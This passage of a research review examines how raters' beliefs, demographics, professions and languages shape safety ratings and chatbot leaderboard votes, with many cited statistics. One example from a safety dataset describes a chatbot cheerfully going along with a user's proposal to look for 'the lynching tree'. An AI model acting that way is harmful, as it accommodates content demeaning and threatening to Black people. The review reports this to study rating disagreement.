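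Demographic group accounts for 4% of the variance between raters (0.01 of 0.25) but only 0.7% of the total variance. Published figures may use either denominator, so they are easy to confuse.

### Beliefs and identities in judgments of offence

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their beliefs. For the anti-Black posts, the researchers report how strongly each characteristic went with a person's average rating of offensiveness. They use a correlation r, whose square is the share of variance explained, or a difference d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

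| Rater's characteristic | Effect size | Implied share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on a scale of racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Woman, compared with man | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Black, compared with White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Race explains little partly because 85% of the raters were White. On a five-point scale, Black raters averaged 3.85 and White raters 3.59.

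Beliefs explained much more of the disagreement than gender or race did, but the comparison favored beliefs because people are unlikely to find a post offensive if they agree with it. The racist-beliefs scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal".

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. For the anti-Black posts, raters' beliefs about race and hate speech were still associated with their ratings, though more weakly, while their race, gender and politics showed no clear association. The smaller sample may have been too small to detect modest effects.

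The direction of the effects also depended on the type of post. Conservative raters found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but found posts in African American English more offensive.

### Safety ratings of conversations and images

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India. In the other, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. Removing careless raters left 104 ratings of each of those 350 conversations.

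Which group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latine raters ranked first on a chance-corrected coefficient, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. This could happen if White raters favored one answer more heavily, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together, with 252 raters. In one conversation they describe, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along with it. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers chose the example because it was striking.

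Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two did in combination. Among South Asian and White raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among East Asian raters, women reported fewer. The gap among East Asian raters is based on only 24 people.

Homan and colleagues also report that rater characteristics and the phase of data collection together explain about 28% of the variation. That figure includes the effect of phase, which made the largest difference, so it doesn't measure demographics alone. Each phase had mostly new raters, and the third also had new conversations.

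A larger study of images gave more precise estimates. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, for harm to themselves and to others. Alpha was 0.24, but it would probably have been higher for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided trained safety raters.

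They report how often a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 50% means no difference:

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters above White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the one for age is too small to matter. The gaps were smaller when people judged harm to others, perhaps because they were all imagining a similar public.

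Combining characteristics such as race and age revealed somewhat larger group differences. The researchers divided agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. If this last group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, agreement within it would be about 0.33, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

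Group differences were also concentrated in particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters to find images that one group would usually flag as unsafe and everyone else usually would not. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, or about 6% per group. Averaging over all 1,000 images would make that disagreement look trivial.

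Saakyan and colleagues applied the same analysis to eight such datasets. Accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 5.2% on average. The reduction was 8.9% for the image study, 7.4% for the larger part of DICES and 2.7% for PRISM. In two of the eight datasets, the improvement could have been due to chance, and excluding them lowers the average to 4.5%. Raters' cultural region explained about as much as demographics did.

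These percentages refer only to the variance between raters. In the two-group example, 5% of that variance would be less than 1% of the total, which is close to Prolific's figure.

### From groups to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership reveals about individual raters. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans to train a model with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to random groups of the same sizes.

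The model predicted ratings no better with real demographic groups than with shuffled ones. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. But the model had already learned from about 17 ratings by each person, so a group label could help only by adding information those ratings lacked. A label could still be useful for predicting the ratings of someone the model has no ratings from.

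For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict 2,614 Americans' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number for each rater improved them far more. For people with no ratings in the training data, the four attributes made almost no difference.

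Nearly all the improvement came from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which the model was using to identify them individually. For raters with common combinations, the attributes gave no consistent benefit.

These tests can miss small group effects. In the two-group example, the best guess is 3 for both groups, so a model that predicts whole numbers gains nothing from knowing the group, even though the groups differ. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting result, a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than rater ID numbers did.

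Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured the share of total variance directly. In ten datasets, everything recorded about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of it. A selection shows how much more depended on the text, or on nothing the researchers could measure:

| Judgment | Rater's characteristics | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44% | 55% |
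| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29% | 68% |
| Toxicity of tweets (Sap and colleagues' raters) | 4.5% | 57% | 39% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 20% | 71% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24% | 65% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 72% | – | 28% |

The two toxicity rows and the presidential vote row include attitudes as well as demographics. The vote row shows that the method can find strong effects where they exist, but it covers a single question that sharply divided the country, while the other rows cover hundreds or thousands of different texts. Part of the unexplained share comes from people who would answer differently if asked again.

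The 4.5% can be reconciled with the 26% for racist beliefs in Sap and colleagues' first study because the two figures describe different kinds of ratings. The 26% describes each person's average over five similar posts, and averaging removes much of the error. The 4.5% comes from single ratings of mixed posts, where conservatives' leniency on some posts and severity on others partly cancel out.

More recent studies have mostly found the same. *Who and What?*, by Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language. In two of them, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model allowed for each rater's general severity. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, but it did not allow for severity. The dataset's 262 raters gave about 50 ratings each, so that analysis treated one unusually severe woman's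 ratings as about 50 independent pieces of evidence about women.

Maurer and colleagues used a deliberately strict method that shrinks small effects towards zero, so their results don't rule out small effects. They did find effects that depended on the content. For example, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. But when they split the raters of another dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

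A study of sexist tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), attributes 92% of the variance to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and error together. The 92% is probably too high, because the majority verdict among men matched the majority verdict among women only 74% of the time.

### Why 1% can still change a ranking

If two equally large groups vote on a close contest, the share of variance that group membership explains is roughly the square of the gap between their vote shares. A gap of 10 percentage points, or 0.10, gives 0.01, which is 1%:

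| Variance explained | Votes for model A in each group | Correct guesses from knowing the group | Difference in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 51% and 49% | 51% | 14 points |
| 0.25% | 52.5% and 47.5% | 52.5% | 35 points |
| 1% | 55% and 45% | 55% | 70 points |
| 4% | 60% and 40% | 60% | 141 points |

If a rater's group explains 1% of the variation in votes, knowing the group lets you guess their vote correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%. Yet model A's lead over model B differs by 70 points between the groups, more than the 50 points that separated Arena's top 50 models in May 2026. This is how HUMAINE, which averages thousands of votes, can find that age shifts models' ranks by several places even though a rater's age barely helps predict their next vote.

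However, the percentages from safety studies don't carry over directly to leaderboards, because much of what those studies measure is general severity, which cancels out when one person compares two answers. A rater who scores everything half a point more harmful still puts the same answer first. To change a ranking, a group has to favour one model's answers over another's, so effects that depend on content matter more than overall averages. Severity matters when a company sets a fixed threshold for what counts as unsafe, because a more severe pool of raters will then block more answers.

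### When attitudes predict better

Attitudes about the thing people are judging tend to predict their ratings better than demographics do, as beliefs about racism did for racist posts. In a less circular example, Maurer and colleagues studied ratings by 4,309 people from several countries and found that the importance raters placed on protecting others from harm predicted their toxicity ratings in both halves of the sample, while no demographic characteristic did so by itself. In another dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether raters were fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed, but those questions are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they explain little.

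The evidence on experience with AI is thinner. *Position* (2026) reports that frequent AI users were more likely to imagine situations in which they would prefer an AI that reasons as people do, in a regression that also included demographics. Frequent use was not linked to most of the other outcomes. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), gender, education and cultural region were the most consistent predictors of what people asked for. People with graduate degrees, for instance, asked for truthfulness more often and politeness less often. Familiarity with language models was only occasionally a predictor. Both studies concern what people say they want, which may differ from how they vote between two answers.

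*Beyond Demographics* used rater identification numbers to show that a rater's earlier judgments predict their later ones better than age, gender, race and education do. But raters in that study had given an average of 56 ratings each, while Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes. Demographic questions take a minute to answer, and censuses provide population totals for many of them, but not for attitudes to hate speech.

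## Experts and general users

Organisers can ask raters about their profession as easily as their age, and profession is more obviously relevant to judgment. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that most people would miss. But "expert ranking" can mean different things. Some organisers count only the votes of people whose profession they know. Others count anyone's vote if the prompt looks like an expert's. Others ask specialists whether each answer is correct, rather than which answer they prefer.

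### Votes sorted by profession

Scale AI holds the résumés of its Showdown voters. For *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort these voters into 12 professions by their latest job title, then analysed 108,176 Showdown contests from May 2024 to November 2025.

Their likelihood-ratio test compares two versions of the ranking formula. The simpler version has a score for each model and terms for style. The fuller version also uses the voter's profession. It is bound to fit at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust, so the test asks whether it fits better than luck would explain:

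LR = 2 × (ln L(full) − ln L(simple))

L is the probability that each fitted version assigns to the votes people actually cast. If profession made no difference, LR would on average equal the number of extra settings (the degrees of freedom), which was 209 here. Chance would rarely move LR more than about 40 from that.

| | LR | Average if profession made no difference | Probability of an LR this high by chance |
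|---|---|---|---|
| Topic ignored | 392.62 | 209 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Topic held constant | 304.65 | 209 | About 1 in 60,000 |

People in different professions clearly vote differently. Holding the topic constant removes about half of the excess over 209, so roughly half of the apparent profession effect comes from differences in what they ask about.

A test on more than 100,000 votes can detect very small effects. If every contest entered the calculation and most were close, the excess means that knowing a voter's profession typically changes the predicted vote by about 2 percentage points (14 rating points), or 1.5 (10 rating points) with topic held constant. Some professions may differ from the rest by much more than this average.

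The topics are also broad. Technology, for example, covers both managing large server systems, where technology professionals wrote half of the prompts, and building and deploying AI models, where they wrote only 19%. Legal and medical professionals asked harder questions in their own fields than other people did. Some of the difference that remains after adjusting for topic may therefore still come from differences in the prompts.

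The standard test also treats each vote as independent, even though some people vote more than once. If repeat voting inflated LR by a quarter, the result with topic held constant would no longer be significant. Most of Scale's users vote only a few times, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

Gu and colleagues compared software engineers' votes with everyone else's in 32,535 contests about code. All four of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 entries (Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without extended reasoning) scored higher with the engineers. Both sets of scores use Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a fixed reference point, so if engineers had just disliked Llama more, every other model would have gained as well. Scale singles out the Claude models, which suggests that their gain was unusual. The comparison group also included people in data, IT and cybersecurity, many of whom presumably write code at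 work, so the gap between professional programmers and true beginners may be wider. It isn't clear from the votes whether engineers were better at recognising good code or just wanted something different, such as a short fix and no tutorial.

### Expert prompts on Arena

Arena launched an expert ranking, Arena Expert, and a set of occupational rankings on 5 November 2025. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from 1 December with style control applied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level on the general ranking and far apart on the expert one:

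| | General | Expert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |
| Opus's lead | −5 | 105 | |
| Votes Opus should win against Grok | 49% | 65% | |

No other model gained as much as Opus 4.5, so this pair is an extreme case. The median change was +15 for models that reason at length before answering and −9 for the rest. But extended reasoning doesn't explain Opus 4.5's gain, since the version that used it gained only about 52 points.

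One of Arena's categories is Expert. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a category ranking uses the usual method but includes only the conversations tagged with that category. For an earlier category, for example, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, scored prompts against a list of difficulty criteria and classified as hard those that met six or more, about a fifth of the total.

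LMArena describes Arena Expert's prompts as coming from "expert users", and Arena (2026) calls the people who wrote them "expert contributors". But a difficult prompt is only indirect evidence of its writer's expertise. Arena Expert may well include a student who pastes in a medical exam question and exclude a surgeon who asks for a birthday poem. Arena's released votes don't list professions, so they can't be used to check whether these users are experts.

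Scale's figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the prompts selected by a filter like this would come from professionals. Legal professionals wrote 3.7% of the legal prompts in Scale's chat application, and health professionals wrote 11% of the health prompts. About 51% of the lawyers' prompts in their own field were highly difficult, as were 61% of the clinicians'. If one in five of everyone else's legal and health prompts were also highly difficult, professionals would have written about 9% of the highly difficult legal prompts and 27% of the highly difficult health prompts. Arena's users may be different, but a ranking for legal prompts could easily be based mostly on votes by people who have never practised law.

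The 105-point gap could therefore come from the prompts, if Opus 4.5 answers hard questions much better than Grok 4.1, or from the raters, if people who ask hard questions would prefer Opus on easy ones too. Comparing the same people's votes on hard and easy prompts would help separate these explanations.

Claude's advantage seems to have continued. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reported in 2026 that Claude led Arena's expert leaderboards for legal and medical uses. Those rankings are also by type of prompt, so they don't establish that lawyers and doctors prefer Claude.

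### Clinicians and scientists as voters

MedArena is a voting site modelled on Arena and open only to clinicians. Clinicians in the US sign in through Doximity, a professional network for doctors, or enter their US healthcare provider identification number, which the site checks. The site asks clinicians elsewhere for credentials but doesn't verify them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes on 12 models from 357 people by 1 November 2025.

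Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 120 points below GPT-4o. Most scores had margins of error of 30 to 55 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but the gap between o1 and GPT-4o is larger than their margins combined.

Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds and an average of two and a half minutes on each comparison. Wu and colleagues believe Arena's voters typically spend only a few seconds, but they don't provide timings.

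The clinicians gave reasons for 153 votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Accuracy may still matter more to doctors than detail, because when both answers are correct, they can only choose between them on other qualities, such as detail.

Formatting also affected clinicians, who favoured answers with more bold text and, to a lesser extent, fewer lists. When Wu and colleagues held style constant, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third. Longer answers won more often, but length had no clear effect once the formula included the other features. Wu and colleagues also warn that an incorrect but persuasive answer could win clinicians' votes, since the site records which answer they prefer, not whether it is correct.

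Specialists can rate answers directly instead. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a test that used 100 real queries from practising physicians and collected 1,800 annotations of the answers. General-purpose models did better than products built for clinicians. But the physicians had originally sent those queries to a general-purpose model, so the sample may favour questions that such models handle well.

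SciArena asks researchers to compare two models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. Its first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The site had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026. For each question, the software finds up to 30 relevant extracts from papers and gives them to both models. The models write answers with citations, and another model then removes any formatting.

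When a second researcher from a similar field rejudged 400 of the comparisons, the two agreed 82% of the time. The site also accepts votes from the wider scientific community. Three SciArena authors reviewed a sample of these votes. Of the 133 they could judge, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compared their researchers with the general users of Search Arena, which ranks models that answer with the help of web searches. In the table, a positive number means that a feature helps an answer win:

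| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the text | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Citations that don't support it | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| Longer answer | 0.14 | 0.33 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while researchers penalised the irrelevant ones. This is some of the best evidence that specialists judge answers differently, though the two groups also asked different questions. A researcher asking about a paper in their own field may already know what it found, whereas someone looking up a holiday destination would have to open each link to check it.

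The researchers on SciArena ranked OpenAI's o3 first, Claude Opus 4.1 second and GPT-5 third, whereas Scale's users ranked the default GPT-5 near the bottom. Scientists may value GPT-5 more than Scale's users do, but formatting could also explain part of the difference. Every answer on SciArena is in plain text, which had lowered o3's rank on Showdown.

### Whether lay raters notice errors

Two 2023 studies tested this more directly. *Style Over Substance* compared crowdworkers with expert annotators on answers of varying length and accuracy. When crowdworkers judged accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. On the usual rating scale, that 8-point gap means a correct answer would beat a badly wrong one only 51% of the time. The experts caught many more errors, although they missed some.

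In the same study, experts preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did when judging helpfulness. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had one group of annotators check answers for specific kinds of error while another judged overall quality. The second group gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers also varied how assertive the answers sounded, and found that this strongly biased judgments of whether they were factual. Asking raters to concentrate on the facts therefore does not fully solve the problem. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so their errors are probably rarer but harder to spot.

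On the Arena maths problems that Jung and colleagues examined, voters chose the right answer over a wrong one 74% of the time. Even this moderate error rate can reverse a close ranking. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 80%, but B's answers look better. When both are right or both are wrong, B wins 55% of the votes. The result then depends on how often voters choose the right answer when only one model has it:

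| Voters choose the right answer | A's share of votes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 51.3% | 9 points |
| 74% | 48.7% | −9 points |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 46.3% | −26 points |

The two models are both right or both wrong in 74% of contests, so B's small advantage in presentation often matters. A's advantage in accuracy matters only in the other 26%, and B wins some of those because it happened to be right.

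Arena has begun to measure accuracy separately, and in July 2026 it launched a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Software extracted more than 2 million claims from answers in about 170,000 contests, and search agents estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true. The average answer contained five claims. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers that length would include at least one false claim.

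In each contest, the answer with the higher average truthfulness wins the factual comparison. By default, these results count for 25% of the combined score, and votes count for the rest. The main leaderboard still ranks models without this adjustment, so visitors have to switch it on.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive link between factual accuracy and popularity, and it calls the two "largely orthogonal". This is limited evidence about voters' ability to catch errors, because accuracy is scored as the average truthfulness of an answer's claims. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim. A refusal contains no claims, so it can tie or win on accuracy but never lose. A voter who knew every fact might still prefer the ten-claim answer, or any answer to a refusal.

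Giving accuracy more weight also moves some companies' models in the opposite direction from Arena Expert. When Arena increased the weight on accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's models rose or stayed level. When LMArena switched to expert prompts, Anthropic's models had the largest average gain of any company's. The two analyses are seven months apart and cover different sets of models, but they suggest that a model can do well on expert prompts without being the most accurate.

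### The dispute over casual voters

Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, describes Arena's voters as random internet users who skim for two seconds and then reward length, bold headings and emojis. The company reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake tin (about 64 square inches) as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches).

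Careful people also disagree with one another, but less often than that. OpenAI's trained contractors disagreed about 27% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers 37% of the time. However, Surge doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties, and it gives no timings to support its two-second figure. SciArena, which has an interest in showing that votes are reliable, found only 9% of its community's votes to be wrong.

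The experiments on lay raters and one well-known episode give critics stronger evidence. The blogger Goedecke recalls that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that seemed tuned to write very long, emoji-filled answers, and it reached second place on Arena. A developer would have little reason to tune a model this way if voters rewarded only substance.

In 2026 Surge AI launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote. Surge recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to compare answers in their own fields, and they may spend hours on a single answer. They use prompts that they sent to a chatbot weeks earlier, so they often know how the matter turned out. This addresses a weakness of instant votes, which people cast before they can know whether, for example, a debugging tip will work. But it also limits the prompts to those from specialists who work for Surge.

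Even with careful reading, experts haven't identified a clear winner among the leading models. In the Antidote ranking for everyday use on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark page, Claude Fable 5 leads with 1099 points, but its margin of error overlaps with those of the next six models, five of which are versions of Gemini.

Arena defends rewarding style in the post on its accuracy ranking, arguing that presentation is part of quality because a chatbot has to communicate well with people. Scale AI makes a related case for its own everyday users, saying that AI should be judged by how well it works for everyone. Most people who use a general assistant are not specialists in whatever they ask about, and Scale's data show that they want different things from specialists. Health professionals were especially likely to ask about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other people asked mostly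 about topics such as sleep, exercise and skin conditions. A panel of cardiologists might prefer a thorough answer that most patients couldn't follow.

That argument is convincing for clarity, tone and length, because users know best whether an answer suited them, but it is much weaker for accuracy. A patient can tell whether an explanation of a prescription makes sense, but usually not whether the dose is right, and a wrong dose harms them however much they liked the explanation. Arena accepts much of this. It cites people's growing reliance on models outside their own areas of knowledge as a reason for adding fact-checking, and says that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

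Nearly everyone in this argument sells something whose value depends on the outcome. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Surge, Scale and Mercor compete to sell AI developers the human data they use to refine their models. Surge and Mercor gain if developers decide that casual votes are worthless and pay for expert judgments instead. Mercor also promotes its own expert-graded benchmarks, called APEX, as an alternative to Arena's anonymous votes. Scale profits from evidence that a rater's profession matters, since it can supply raters by profession. Arena sells evaluations based on votes from the public, so it has an equally direct interest in defending them.

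## Language, country and culture

Arena's released votes contain no personal details, so researchers looking for national or cultural differences in preferences often sort the votes by prompt language.

### What a prompt's language can stand for

A language is what someone writes in, a country is where they live, and a culture is a set of values and habits that people share. The three overlap, but you can't infer one from another. For example, many of Showdown's users in Asia seem to write in a European language.

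Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B on English prompts but only 40% on Polish ones. Poles may have different tastes. But raters with identical tastes could produce the same reversal:

| Explanation | How it could reverse the result | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | A writes clumsy Polish | Have bilingual people judge both versions |
| Fluency | Many people who prompt in English use it as a second language and miss awkward phrasing that native Polish speakers notice | Compare native and second-language raters on the same answers |
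| Local knowledge | Polish raters ask about Polish taxes, and A gets them wrong | Leave out questions about local matters |
| Recruitment | The Polish voters are mostly students and the English ones mostly programmers | Compare people of the same age, education and job |
| Culture | Poles prefer B's manner even when everything above is equal | Hold everything above constant |

The groups may also ask about different subjects, and Jung and colleagues found that Arena's ranking changes with the subject.

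### Arena's votes by language

Khalaf and colleagues compared 23 models using Arena votes from April to July 2025 in the four most common prompt languages: 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. Poland has fewer than 40 million people, so Polish probably ranked second because the site had become well known there.

They then looked for pairs of models whose winner changed with the language. In four of the five pairs with the most disagreement, English voters were on one side and the other three groups on the other:

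| Winner in English | English votes | Winner in the other languages | Chinese, Polish and Russian votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 54 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5, 17 and 10 |
| Gemma 3 | 64 | Llama 4 Maverick | 8, 13 and 13 |
| Mistral Medium | 127 | Llama 4 Maverick | 19, 30 and 14 |
| o4-mini | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10, 28 and 11 |

These samples are very small. With five Chinese votes, a three-to-two split counts as a majority. The 23 models form 253 possible pairs, so an average pair had about 100 English votes and 10 Chinese ones, and a win rate based on 10 votes has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Even if two models were equally good in every language, the English majority would differ from the majorities in all three other languages one time in eight by chance. Forty evenly matched pairs would produce about five such reversals. As with PRISM's regional rankings,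 the most extreme results from a long list of small samples are weak evidence.

Some of the variation between language groups is probably real, because a mix of models chosen to suit the worst-served language also did better for that language on votes set aside for testing, as with HUMAINE's ethnic groups. But this doesn't show that the groups differ in culture. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, might just write better Polish than its English rank would suggest.

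In the much larger set of votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, people rejected both answers at similar rates in English (17.2%) and Chinese (18.6%).

### The French government's arena

compar:IA has far more French votes than these samples have in Polish or Chinese. France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, DINUM, opened it to the public in October 2024. The project grew out of a search for French training data that would respect copyright. Termignon and colleagues, who work on the site, note that French made up only 0.16% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2. The site has two aims: to teach the public about AI models and to publish French prompts and votes for others to use. By 7 February 2026 it had attracted more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes.

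Visitors need no account. They vote much as they would on Arena, and afterwards the site estimates how much energy the models used.

Termignon and colleagues say that users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruiting through schools and similar institutions reinforces this. Few conversations involve professional work, because users know that the site may publish whatever they type. The team also removes about 5% of conversations from the published data because they appear to contain personal details. The way the team presents the site may encourage questions about French language and culture, which would reward local knowledge more than everyday use does.

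The site collects no personal details, so nobody can tell whether its voters live in France or Senegal, or how they compare with the French public.

### What won French votes

*What Wins a Vote?* examined 137,293 decisive votes on French prompts, covering 116 models. The researchers extended the ranking formula in the same way as Arena's style control, but added measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence length. In the table, two models are otherwise evenly matched, and one answer has more of a feature by a typical amount (one standard deviation):

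| Feature | Expected share of votes for the answer with more of it |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 52.6% |
| Length | 52.0% |
| Headings | 51.6% |
| Emojis | 50.8% |
| Lists | No clear effect |

Readability added little. The researchers measured variety of vocabulary by the share of different words in each run of about 50, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The study can't show whether the result reflects French schooling, which teaches pupils to avoid repeating words, because it has no votes in other languages to compare and because an answer full of technical terms would also count as varied.

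Bold text helped much less in longer conversations. In a version of the formula that included only formatting, it raised an answer's expected share to 56.5% when the voter had sent one message, but to only 51.8% when they had sent several. Perhaps people who continue a conversation can judge by more than appearance. Because they chose to continue, they may also have had different questions or habits from the start.

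These effects are small for any one vote, but they add up when a model formats nearly everything it writes. When the formula held formatting constant, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th. Much of the French company's advantage with French voters therefore seems to come from formatting, which Arena's voters also reward, rather than from national taste or better French.

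Style control had an even larger effect on some models on the public leaderboard. On 27 July 2026, it moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

That may look like a correction, but adjusting for style didn't bring the ranking closer to measures of capability. The table gives rank correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and with Arena's rankings before style control:

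| Compared with | Models in common | compar:IA, unadjusted | Formatting held constant | All features held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Arena, all languages | 49 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Arena, French prompts | 40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Holding formatting constant slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven capability tests that had enough models in common. Each drop could have been due to chance, so the adjustment may have made no difference, or it may even have removed some credit that well-organised answers deserved. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium are also missing from the Epoch comparison, so it can't show whether their large moves were improvements.

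The comparison with Arena is a rough test of how much language matters. The ranking from compar:IA's voters is no closer to Arena's French ranking than to its overall one, which suggests that writing in French is not what sets those voters apart. However, Arena's French ranking is presumably based on far fewer votes, and the extra noise could hide a closer match.

### Arenas for smaller languages

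The team behind compar:IA is adapting the site for other European languages, starting with Danish, and wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language. By February 2026 it had collected 1,240 Danish prompts.

Ranking models is harder with fewer votes, as a Slovene arena shows. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes the site, where Slovene users write prompts in Slovene and vote as they would on Arena. On 13 January 2026, Zlatorog, a model specialised for Slovene, ranked 23rd, having won 45.2% of its contests. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 12B ranked 25th with 42.6%. Each had fewer than 170 votes, which gives a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points, so their order doesn't show whether specialising in Slovene helped. Neither ranked near the top, however, so specialising in a language is evidently not enough to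 win over its speakers.

### Speech in ten Indian languages

In India, researchers can vary the language while keeping the country the same. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared seven text-to-speech systems on sentences in ten languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Urdu. It collected more than 120,000 comparisons from 1,915 native speakers in 22 states. To qualify, raters had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, then explain their choices in a second test. Only 114 of the raters were over 40.

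Each rater listened to two recordings of the same sentence and chose the better one, or marked both as good or both as bad. The software locked that vote before showing six more detailed questions, so the questions couldn't influence it. They covered clarity, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, background noise, and words added or left out.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in nine of the ten languages and was nearly level with ElevenLabs' v3 in Marathi. The order of the next three systems (ElevenLabs v3, Sonic 3 and Bulbul v3) varied between languages, but the margins were small. IndicF5, an open-source system built for Indian languages, was at or near the bottom in every language.

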